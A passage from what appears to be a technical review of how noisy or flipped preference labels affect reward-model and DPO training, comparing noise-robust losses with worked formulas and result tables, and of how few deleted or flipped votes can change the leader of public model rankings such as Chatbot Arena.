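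A developer can't assume that a number from one of these studies applies to their own data, but they can repeat the experiment on that data without knowing its flip rate. Adding random flips at a rate f multiplies the net push by 1 − 2f whatever errors the labels already contain, so f = 0.10 removes a fifth of it. If quality hardly changes, the data can probably tolerate some more noise. Quality falls faster as noise increases, so removing ten percentage points of existing error should improve quality less than adding ten points would reduce it.

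### A bound on error under random flips

Im and Li prove that training can tolerate a flip rate close to one half under certain conditions. They simplify the problem by giving every prompt the same two possible answers, such as "yes" and "no". The model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of d numbers that we can picture as a direction in space. Prompts whose right answer is "yes" cluster around one direction, and those whose right answer is "no" cluster around another. The parameter γ measures how tight the clusters are. Each of the N training labels is flipped independently with probability ε, and training stops early, before the model has fitted the labels closely.

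If the clusters are far enough apart and

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

then, with a probability of at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²), the model's error rate on new prompts is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

Here c is a constant, and O(·) omits another constant factor. The flip rate ε appears only in the condition, so the guarantee is the same for clean labels and for any ε below the threshold.

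Training can tolerate some randomly flipped labels because it averages over many examples. Early in training, the model moves roughly in the average direction of the updates from the labelled examples. Flipping a random fraction ε of the labels multiplies the length of this average by 1 − 2ε but doesn't change its direction. Sampling adds a random error proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. The model still moves in nearly the right direction as long as the shortened average is clearly larger than this error.

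With 100,000 labels instead of 1,000, √(log N/N) is about an eighth as large, so the tolerable flip rate moves closer to one half. Looser clusters lower the tolerable rate. Reducing γ from 2 to 1/8 raises the factor (2 + γ)/γ from 2 to 17, and offsetting that takes about 70 times as many labels, ignoring the logarithm. The number of labels needed is also proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same multiplier as in a comparison between two models. This multiplier is 25 at ε = 0.40 and 100 at ε = 0.45, which agrees with the steep losses that Gao and colleagues saw at high flip rates without the extra labels.

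The bound doesn't give a safe flip rate for a real dataset, because its constants are unspecified. It can also be too loose to help. With 512-dimensional embeddings, the exponential is practically zero at γ = 1 but 0.47 at γ = 1/8, where the bound guarantees almost nothing. Choosing between two fixed answers is simpler than comparing two essays, and ordering pairs correctly doesn't ensure good writing. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, found that a model can gain accuracy on weak preferences while losing accuracy on strong ones, and then write worse responses.

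Im and Li tested the trend on language models with statements about particular traits. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average embeddings of the two groups were 18.3 units apart for a willingness to make "acausal trades" (deals between parties who can't communicate) and 5.1 apart for a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy stayed high up to a higher flip rate on the first trait, while on the second it soon approached a straight-line decline to 50%. The instruction-tuned version of the model separated both traits more widely and was more robust, and a 3-billion-parameter model separated them least and was the least robust. This may be another reason Nishimori and colleagues' instruction-tuned model lost so little. But even 18.3 units is only about 13% of the length of a typical embedding, so the experiments support the trend more than the theorem's exact conditions.

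Im and Li suggest measuring this separation before choosing a training method. Noisy labels make the separation look smaller than it is, because mixing a fraction ε of each group into the other multiplies the distance between their averages by 1 − 2ε.

### Training only on pairs with high agreement

If wrong labels do harm, keeping only the pairs on which annotators agree might help. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 pairs: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range, and one drawn at random. The sets were equal in size so that the amount of data would not affect the comparison.

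The balanced set gave the most accurate reward model on 1,267 randomly chosen test pairs, and the low-agreement set gave by far the least accurate. Gooding and Mansoor also used the reward models to train a small summariser and scored its summaries by their overlap with reference summaries. The balanced set again did best, while the high-agreement set produced no improvement on two of the three overlap measures, ROUGE-2 (shared two-word phrases) and ROUGE-L (longer shared sequences).

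The reward models also learned different things from their training sets. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with expert ratings of other summaries, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. The high-agreement model did better on factual consistency, at 0.75 against 0.35 for the balanced model. The balanced model did better on coherence, at 0.54 against 0.35, and on relevance, at 0.74 against 0.51. People tend to agree when one summary is plainly worse, so a set of unanimous pairs has few examples of finer differences.

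Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, found something similar with simulated walking figures. Fifty people judged each pair of short movement clips. The researchers trained figures on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 random ones. A score of 1 means that a figure did as well as one trained on the task's true reward:

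| Task | Random pairs | Pairs with most agreement | Pairs with least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Standing | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Running | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.87 |

Selecting for agreement made the results worse on two tasks, and the gain on the third was within one standard deviation. The comparison is rough because, with only 173 usable pairs, 27 appeared in both the highest and lowest sets. Teaching a figure to walk also differs greatly from teaching a model to write.

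Gao and colleagues did find a benefit from filtering. They kept only pairs on which their reward model gave one response at least an 80% chance of winning. This removed over half of the data but improved the results under stochastic and Gaussian noise, which mostly corrupt close pairs. It didn't help against random noise, because random flips are equally common among clear and close pairs. A 99% threshold left too little data and made the model worse. But the filter used the same scores that defined the correct labels, so a developer who had those scores could correct every label instead of filtering.

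The two studies with human votes support removing the pairs that divide annotators most evenly, but neither supports keeping only the unanimous ones. Either policy requires several votes per pair. At five votes each, 2,000 pairs cost as much to label as 10,000 pairs with one vote, and these experiments didn't test whether selecting pairs by agreement is worth that cost.

### The ceiling that noisy test labels set

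Developers usually check a reward model by counting how often it prefers the response that annotators chose in a held-out test set. Errors in the test labels lower this figure even if training went perfectly. A model with true accuracy a matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)a$$

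With ε = 0.16, a perfect model scores 84%. Reversing the formula turns a measured accuracy of 72% into

$$a = \frac{0.72 - 0.16}{1 - 2 \times 0.16} = \frac{0.56}{0.68} \approx 82\%$$

The same 72% means something quite different at other flip rates:

| Flip rate of the test labels | Score of a perfect model | True accuracy if the score is 72% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 74% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 78% |
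| 0.16 | 84% | 82% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 94% |
| 0.30 | 70% | Impossible |

A score above the ceiling shows that an assumption has failed. The flip rate may be lower than the developer thought, or the model may have learned to repeat the annotators' errors.

The corrected accuracy is less precise than the measured one. With 2,000 test pairs, the 95% interval around the measured 72% is about two points either way. Dividing by 0.68 widens it to about three points, which gives a corrected range of roughly 79% to 85%. Uncertainty about ε adds to this. In the earlier example with 500 doubly labelled pairs, ε could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.19, which alone moves the corrected accuracy between 80% and 85%. Label noise also shrinks measured differences between models, so a true three-point lead appears as two points at ε = 0.16.

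The correction overestimates accuracy when the same pairs are hard for both the model and the annotators. Suppose half of the test pairs are easy, with a flip rate of 2% and a model accuracy of 98%. On the hard half, the flip rate is 30% and the model is right 66% of the time. The average flip rate is still 16%, and the model agrees with 76% of the noisy labels. From these two figures, the formula estimates an accuracy of 89%, but the true accuracy is 82%.

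Collecting several votes on each test pair raises the ceiling on measured accuracy and shrinks the correction for label noise. With independent errors at ε = 0.16, a majority of three votes is right on 93% of pairs, compared with 84% for a single vote. The extra votes are affordable because test sets are small compared with training sets. Close calls need separate treatment. If 60% of careful people prefer one response, a model that always picks that response matches only 60% of single votes, even though it makes no mistakes.

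### Errors with a pattern

Experiments with random flips can't show how much harm systematic errors do. Gao and colleagues concluded that the amount of noise mattered more than its type, but none of their three types consistently favoured long answers, flattering answers or any other kind. Two of them, stochastic and Gaussian noise, only concentrate errors on close pairs. The averaging argument behind Im and Li's bound also depends on errors not favouring one kind of answer, because errors that do would change the direction of the average vector as well as shorten it.

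For example, suppose the better response is the longer one in half of all pairs. In one dataset, 20% of labels are wrong at random, and the longer response is labeled better in 50% of pairs. In another, annotators are always right when the better response is longer and wrong 40% of the time when it is shorter. The overall flip rate is still 20%, but the longer response is now labeled better in 70% of pairs, and a model can learn to prefer length. A reward model that always chose the longer response would match 70% of test labels from the same annotators. With ε = 0.20, the correction for noisy test labels would estimate its true accuracy at 83%, when it is 50%.

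Some researchers have begun to inject label errors that follow a pattern. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes the chance of flipping a label depend on the features of each pair. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with length-based flips that favor shorter responses. With the length-based flips, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels did worse than plain DPO at flip rates of 20% and above. These experiments show how a chosen bias would affect a model, but not whether the annotators have that bias or another that wasn't tested.

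## Loss functions that allow for wrong labels

A developer who can't find the wrong labels in a dataset can still reduce the harm they do by changing the training objective to a noise-robust loss. Each of these losses relies on an assumption about how the errors arise. In published tests at high flip rates, their advantage over plain DPO ranges from nothing to more than 20 points of win rate.

### Why surprising labels pull hardest

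Let Δ be the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, which is DPO's implicit score for the recorded winner minus its implicit score for the recorded loser. The loss is then L(w,l) = −log σ(Δ), and the gradient from each label is scaled by σ(−Δ). This factor is 0.12 if the model already scores the recorded winner higher by 2, and 0.88 if it scores the recorded loser higher by 2. When the model orders a pair correctly by that margin, a wrong label therefore produces a gradient more than seven times as large as a correct label would.

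This weighting is sensible when the labels are correct, because the model has most to learn from the pairs it gets wrong. With random flips, training settles at the gap where the opposing pulls balance, which is the ln((1 − ε)/ε) given in the previous section. At ε = 0.10, one wrong label with a pull of 0.90 offsets nine correct labels with a pull of 0.10 each.

Developers can't easily find wrong labels by looking for pairs with high losses either. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) flipped some of the labels on summarisation pairs, then trained a model on them with DPO. Among the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, only about 34% had flipped labels. With their own loss, described below, the share was 60%.

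### Smoothing and debiasing

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies label smoothing. It treats every label as if it were partly its own opposite:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) + \varepsilon\,L(l,w)$$

Here L(l,w) is the loss with the recorded loser as the winner. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead and rescale the result. They call this robust DPO (rDPO):

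$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The rDPO loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the correct label. To prove this, suppose w really is the better response. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε, so the average loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L(w,l) - \varepsilon L(l,w)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L(l,w) - \varepsilon L(w,l)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

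The two L(l,w) terms cancel. What remains is L(w,l) multiplied by ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1.

At ε = 0.20, the weights are 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 on the recorded order and −0.2/0.6 = −0.33 on the reverse. If one of five labels is wrong, the correct order gets an average weight of (4 × 1.33 − 0.33)/5 = 1, and the wrong order gets (1.33 − 4 × 0.33)/5 = 0.

The two methods push in opposite directions. Since L(l,w) = L(w,l) + Δ, we can rewrite them as

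$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = L(w,l) + \varepsilon\Delta, \qquad L_{\text{rDPO}} = L(w,l) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\Delta$$

cDPO penalises a large gap and rDPO rewards one. Flips have already shrunk the gap that a perfectly fitted DPO model would learn, to 1.4 at ε = 0.20 for a pair whose better response should always win. cDPO shrinks it further, to about 0.75. This guards against overconfidence in any one label, but the model also learns less from the correct ones.

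### The price of removing the bias

The variance of the rDPO loss on a pair is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,\Delta^2$$

and it grows quickly as ε approaches one half:

| Flip rate | Weight on the recorded order | Weight on the reverse order | Variance at a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.30 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.3 |
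| 0.40 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 6.0 |
| 0.45 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 25 |

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the variance stays bounded if the developer leaves out the division by 1 − 2ε, which doesn't change the best-fitting model. But leaving it out also shrinks the useful signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't improve. Debiasing removes the distortion caused by flipped labels but doesn't recover the lost information, so rDPO needs more pairs than DPO does with clean labels. Under their bound for a simplified model, it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many, the same multiplier as in a comparison between two models.

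The rDPO loss also has no lower limit, since the loss on any single label keeps falling as the gap grows. Wrong labels on similar pairs offset this on average, but not if the model memorises individual labels. The proof avoids the problem by limiting the size of the model's parameters. In practice, a developer would have to stop training in time.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on film reviews. GPT-2-large, a small and old language model, continued the opening words of a review, and the better continuation was the one a sentiment classifier rated more positive. After the researchers flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs, the average sentiment score was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with cDPO. DPO with clean labels also scored 0.99. The same correction can be used in the loss for a separate reward model, where it raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. Smoothing the labels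 for the reward model raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87.

This was a favourable test because the flips were random, the researchers knew the flip rate, and they had removed pairs with similar scores, which left few that were hard to judge.

### When the flip rate is misjudged

Suppose the true flip rate is ε but the developer enters e. Averaging over flips as before gives the correct order a weight of (1 − ε − e)/(1 − 2e) and the wrong order a weight of (ε − e)/(1 − 2e).

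If ε = 0.20 and e = 0.10, the weights are 0.875 and 0.125. Training then behaves as if 12.5% of the labels were flipped, so the correction removes part of the noise. If e = 0.30, the weights are 1.25 and −0.25, and the loss keeps pushing the model towards a larger gap, however confident it already is. An overestimate is therefore more dangerous than an underestimate of the same size.

Overestimating the error rate e also distorts close calls. Suppose annotators make no mistakes and 60% of careful people prefer one response. With e = 0.20, the best-fitting model gives that response a probability of (0.60 − 0.20)/0.60 = 67%. A response that 80% of people prefer gets a probability of 100%. A developer can apply the same correction to a win rate, where it also fails if the disagreement isn't error.

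Liang and colleagues object that rDPO tolerates noise only if e is exactly right, which developers can't ensure. An underestimate still helps, as the first case shows. But agreement data are a poor guide to e, because very different flip rates can produce the same kappa. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest cross-validation, which means training with several values of e and keeping the one that does best on held-out pairs. Random flips in the held-out labels don't change which model should do best on them, but a shared bias can.

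### Symmetric losses that need no flip rate

A loss ℓ(Δ) is symmetric if ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) always equals the same constant, K. Under random flips its average is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon K$$

With a symmetric loss, the flips multiply the expected loss by a positive number and add a constant, as long as ε is below one half. Neither change affects which model has the lowest loss, so the developer doesn't need to know the exact value of ε. The DPO loss isn't symmetric, because L(w,l) + L(l,w) grows with the size of the gap.

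Nishimori and colleagues recommend two symmetric losses for preference training. The sigmoid loss is 1/(1 + e^Δ). The ramp loss falls linearly from 1 at Δ = −1 to 0 at Δ = 1 and is flat on either side. Both are also bounded, so no label can add more than 1 to the total loss. ROPO's loss combines the DPO loss and the sigmoid loss, giving the sigmoid loss α times the weight of the DPO loss. Liang and colleagues mostly set α to 14.

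The next table gives the pull of one label at different gaps, with ε = 0.20 for cDPO and rDPO. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because a different learning rate could rescale the whole row.

| Loss | Δ = −4 | Δ = −2 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| rDPO | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
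| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Sigmoid | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

DPO, cDPO and rDPO all give the most weight to labels that contradict the model. ROPO and the sigmoid loss give the most weight to labels on pairs that the model scores about equally, and little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model, whether the label or the model is wrong. These two losses therefore depend on a starting model that ranks most pairs sensibly, and they are slow to correct one that scores the wrong responses much higher.

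Symmetric losses also train the model as if every majority were unanimous. If 60% of careful people prefer a response, the sigmoid loss is lowest when the model gives that response a 100% probability of being preferred. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that these losses preserve the order of responses but not the strength of the preference. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss in ROPO partly for this reason, since less certain preferences may protect minority views.

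A symmetric loss can still perform poorly. On the handwritten-digit task from the previous section, with 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 70.8% with the ramp loss, 68.8% with the sigmoid loss and 58.3% with the standard loss. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − Δ, is symmetric but unbounded. It reached 61.6% with the flipped labels and 77.7% without them, compared with 89.8% for the standard loss without flips. As ε nears one half, rDPO resembles the unhinged loss more closely, because the term that rewards a large gap dominates.

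### A comparison over ten seeds

Nishimori and colleagues also compared these losses on language models, using the set-up described earlier for plain DPO. They gave rDPO the true rate of added flips, and they tested ROPO's loss without the other parts of that method. The win rates are averages over ten random seeds:

| Loss | Anthropic, no added flips | Anthropic, 40% | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% |
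|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| cDPO | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

On Anthropic's data with 40% of the labels flipped, the sigmoid loss was 2.5 points ahead of DPO. It was already 1.3 points ahead without added flips, so only about half of its lead can come from tolerating them. Adding the flips lowered performance by 4.9 points with DPO, and by slightly more with ROPO's loss (5.1) and the ramp loss (5.8). The evidence for tolerance is better on UltraFeedback, where performance fell by 4.8 points with DPO, 2.6 with the sigmoid loss and 1.7 with the ramp loss.

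The lead without added flips could arise because the robust loss also tolerates the errors already in the original labels, or because it suits this model and this judge. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, and there may be others.

The seeds varied only the responses that each trained model generated, so the significance tests don't account for random variation between training runs, which could matter for differences of one or two points. Even with this variation left out, the difference between the sigmoid loss and ROPO's loss was not significant on Anthropic's data with 40% of labels flipped.

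### Preparing for the worst case

Distributionally robust methods train the model to do well on the worst case among distributions close to the observed data, without assuming a flip rate. Dr. DPO (2025) applies this to the dataset as a whole. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, argue that this is too cautious, because the worst case may involve prompts and responses that rarely occur. Their alternative, DPO-PRO, takes the distribution of prompts and responses as given and allows for errors only in the preferences.

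DPO-PRO needs a soft score q for each pair, which is an estimate of the probability that people prefer the first response. During training it replaces q with the least favourable value in the range

$$q \pm \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

where ρ sets the degree of caution. If the model leans towards the first response, training uses the lower end, and if it leans towards the second, the upper end. With q = 0.60 and ρ = 0.1, the range runs from about 0.45 to 0.75. It includes 0.50, so the model does best by not taking a side. With q = 0.90, the lower end is about 0.81 and the model still learns a clear preference.

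The range shrinks to a single point when q is 0 or 1, so with one vote per pair DPO-PRO is ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest getting soft scores by querying an AI judge repeatedly or by converting a reward model's scores into probabilities. Several human votes per pair would also work. Like cDPO, DPO-PRO makes the model more cautious but doesn't undo the flips. A pair with a true score of 0.90 has a score of 0.66 after 30% flips, and at ρ = 0.1 the lower end of the range is 0.51, so the model learns almost nothing from that pair.

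Kim and colleagues trained a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-mini, on UltraFeedback pairs. DPO-PRO's win rates depend on ρ:

| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO | 40.3–43.2% | 33.3–35.2% | 28.0–29.0% |

DPO-PRO did worse than DPO until most of the labels were wrong. Its lead when 60% of the labels were flipped has little practical value, because at that rate a method does better by learning less from the labels, and a developer who knew the rate would reverse them all.

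The paper's main application is a maternal health programme in India, where the model writes a scoring rule for deciding which mothers staff should phone. DPO-PRO's rules scored better than DPO's when judged against rules written by people, both with the original labels and with 30% of them flipped. But every method scored higher with the flips than without them, so the test doesn't measure noise tolerance cleanly. Kim and colleagues suggest that the AI-generated labels were already very noisy and that the flips kept the models from fitting accidental patterns.

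### Two proposals from July 2026

Wang and colleagues model how the recorded label came about. If the model's preferences are right, the probability of the recorded label is (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ). Their loss, called unbiased DPO (UDPO), is the negative logarithm of this probability, apart from a constant:

$$L_{\text{UDPO}} = -\log \frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

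Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered the same loss in 2024 and rejected it because its average over flips differs from the clean DPO loss. With the correct ε, however, minimizing the loss still recovers the true preferences, because the best-fitting model combines them with ε to predict how often each label appears in the flipped data.

UDPO handles surprising labels better than rDPO. At ε = 0.20, its loss on a label can vary by at most ln 4 ≈ 1.4, and the label's pull drops from 0.30 at a gap of 0 to 0.05 at a gap of −4. The choice between the two losses also matters when annotators vary in quality. Both derivations apply to each label separately, so a developer who has estimated flip rates from gold items can use a different ε for each annotator. When the model is undecided on a pair, rDPO gives a label a pull of 0.56 if the annotator's ε is 0.05 and 1.00 if it is 0.25, and relies on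 averaging to cancel the less reliable annotator's errors. UDPO gives more weight to the more reliable annotator's label, with pulls of 0.45 and 0.25 respectively.

Wang and colleagues prove that UDPO still reaches the right answer if the developer overestimates ε. The proof assumes that every pair has a better response that careful people would always choose, which isn't true of close calls. If people split 60–40 on a pair and none of the labels are errors, UDPO with ε set to 0.40 treats the majority's choice as certain.

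In their experiments, Wang and colleagues tuned each method's settings and had GPT-5 compare the trained models' responses with those of the starting model. These are the win rates for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Method | Anthropic, no added flips | Anthropic, 40% | Summaries, no added flips | Summaries, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 56.1% |
| cDPO | 85.3% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
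| rDPO | 88.0% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 82.9% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 77.2% |

UDPO led on Anthropic's data, and Dr. DPO led on summaries. On summaries, UDPO led DPO by 21 points at 40% flips, but it already led by 14 points with no added flips. IPO, an alternative to DPO that makes no allowance for flips, also scored 86.5% without added flips. Plain DPO may therefore have had some other problem on this task, such as overfitting. The gains were smaller for separate reward models, where the matching loss raised this Llama model's average win rate from 75.5% to 79.4%.

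These results conflict with the ten-seed comparison. At 40% flips on Anthropic's data, rDPO was almost 15 points ahead of DPO here but 0.1 points ahead in that comparison. The studies differ in that Nishimori and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, used the same β for every method and had a different judge. Neither study shows which of these differences matters, so a developer can't assume that rDPO's advantage will carry over to another training set-up.

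The other proposal learns a weight for each pair. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, prove that suitable weights can exactly cancel the effect of flipped labels if the developer can tune them against the true preferences. Developers rarely have those, so the practical method, PACMR-DPO, translates each prompt into Chinese and back, then adjusts the weights so that the model makes the same choice between the two responses as it did with the original wording. The proof doesn't cover this substitute. A model that always prefers the longer response passes this consistency test perfectly, because translating the prompt doesn't change the responses.

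Qu and colleagues tested the method with 20%, 30% and 40% flips. At 20% on the summarisation data, pairs with correct labels had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33, which lowers the effective flip rate from 20% to about 10%. At 40% on Anthropic's data, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the effective flip rate was still 39%. In that test, PACMR-DPO's responses beat plain DPO's in 40.6% of comparisons and lost in about 17%, with the rest tied. rDPO won slightly more often, at 41.4%. PACMR-DPO's advantage in that test can't have come mainly from recognising flipped labels.

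A simpler version weighted each pair by σ(Δ), the probability the model gives the recorded label. If training holds this weight fixed during each update, the pull becomes σ(Δ)σ(−Δ), the same as under the sigmoid loss. This version won more comparisons than it lost against plain DPO in all six tests. It came close to the learned weights in several tests but did clearly worse than them on summaries when 40% of labels were flipped. These results provide some independent support for the sigmoid loss.

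### Losses at low noise

Robust losses can do worse than DPO when the labels are fairly clean. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and compared its responses with those of an older OpenAI model:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| cDPO | 76.3% | 63.6% | 58.9% |
| rDPO | 87.0% | 84.5% | 83.2% |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
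| Full ROPO | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

ROPO's loss overtook DPO somewhere below 20% added flips, and rDPO only between 20% and 40%. The result without added flips is less certain, because Liang and colleagues took DPO's 90.6% from a published model instead of training their own.

The full method alternates between training and removing the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. It also has the model write new responses to the removed prompts and labels these as worse than the original ones. Liang and colleagues call the filtering the most effective part, but in this table the change of loss contributed more. At 40% flips, the new loss added 3.7 points and the filtering another 1.7, while the new responses slightly lowered the result. (They did help without added flips.)

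cDPO has the weakest record. It scored below DPO in every comparison described here without added flips, and its results at 40% were mixed. Its tendency to shrink gaps that flips have already shrunk may be part of the reason.

Developers who don't know their flip rate have some reason to try the sigmoid loss first, since it doesn't require an estimate of that rate and performed no worse than DPO in Nishimori and colleagues' language-model tests. A fair comparison would tune plain DPO as carefully as the sigmoid loss and repeat training with several seeds.

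### Errors that depend on the response

The guarantees for rDPO and the symmetric losses assume that flips do not depend on the content of a pair. The annotators described earlier violate this assumption because they made errors only when the better response was shorter. They erred on 40% of those pairs, so they chose the longer response 70% of the time instead of 50%. An rDPO loss set to their average flip rate of 0.20 raises that share to (0.70 − 0.20)/0.60 = 83%. The correction makes the bias worse because it treats some of the votes for shorter responses as errors, although all of them were correct.

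A symmetric loss multiplies each pair's contribution by 1 − 2ε, where ε is that pair's flip rate. Pairs whose better response is longer keep their full weight, while the others keep 0.2 of theirs. A model that could judge each pair perfectly would still learn the right order, but a real model has to compromise between pairs, and the first group counts five times as much as the second. Nishimori and colleagues list errors that depend on the pair as a limitation of their analysis.

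Wang and colleagues extend their theory to such errors, provided that the highest flip rate on any pair is below one half and the developer sets ε at least that high. In the length example, ε must be at least 0.40, although the average flip rate is 0.20. A developer can't work out the highest rate from the average, and with ε at 0.40, UDPO turns many near-even preferences into certain ones.

None of these methods can recover the correct order for a type of pair if most of its labels are wrong. Nishimori and colleagues motivate their work with the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's responses to those of an older model. That annotator mislabels every pair in which the older model did better, so the flip rate on those pairs is 100%, but the paper's theorem requires rates below 50%. A training algorithm can't distinguish such labels from a true preference for GPT-4's style.

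## Preference votes in public rankings and model releases

Preference votes help determine which model tops a public ranking and whether a developer releases an update. Much of the evidence on rankings concerns Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena and now called Arena. The release example is a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI launched after favourable user tests and withdrew within days.

### How few votes can change the leader

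Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change a ranking's leader. For each vote, they estimated how much deleting it would change the gap between two models' scores. They then deleted the votes whose removal they estimated would narrow the gap most and refitted the Bradley–Terry model. This confirmed the reversals they report, though deleting even fewer votes might have been enough.

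On a public Chatbot Arena dataset, deleting two of the 57,477 votes was enough to change which model ranked first. Two preview versions of GPT-4 held the top two places, and the paper is inconsistent about which was ahead. According to its appendix, both deleted votes were losses by the same preview to much weaker models. One user had asked how to package Python classes, and the other wanted C++ project ideas for a CV. GPT-5.1 judged GPT-4's answer clearly better both times. Such upsets have a large effect on a score, because a loss is 0.9 below expectation when the formula gives a model a 90% chance of winning, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal.

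Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to flipped and added votes. A flip takes a win from one model and gives it to the other, so it usually does the work of two deletions. These are the numbers of changes that replaced the leader:

| Dataset | Votes or games | Deletions (Huang and colleagues) | Deletions (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Flips (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
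|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | About 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| Men's tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Both searches are approximate, so the counts are upper limits. The approximation may explain the gap between 18 and 179 on WebDev Arena. Adding nine votes also changed the leader on Chatbot Arena, but adding up to 5% more votes never changed the leader on MT-Bench.

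The basketball result shows that first place can be fragile even when the labels are accurate. The winner of each game is not in doubt, yet removing 17 of almost 110,000 games changes the top team. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking is more robust because it uses expert annotators and carefully written questions. But MT-Bench also compares only six models, which may differ more in quality. When an AI judge replaced the experts, changing the top model still required removing 40 of 2,400 judgments.

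### Why narrow intervals don't prevent this

The two GPT-4 previews at the top of Chatbot Arena were practically tied. Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes in each of 100 trials, and the leader changed in 23 of them. Deleting that share of votes typically moves the gap between two scores by about a tenth of its standard error, so 23 changes imply a lead of roughly 0.07 standard errors, far short of the 1.96 needed for significance. A confidence interval for the difference would have shown readers that the votes hadn't settled first place.

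A statistically significant lead can also depend on a small share of the votes. In a direct comparison with n votes and no ties, a narrow lead becomes significant when wins exceed losses by about 1.96√n. Deleting that many wins erases the lead, so the share of votes it depends on is

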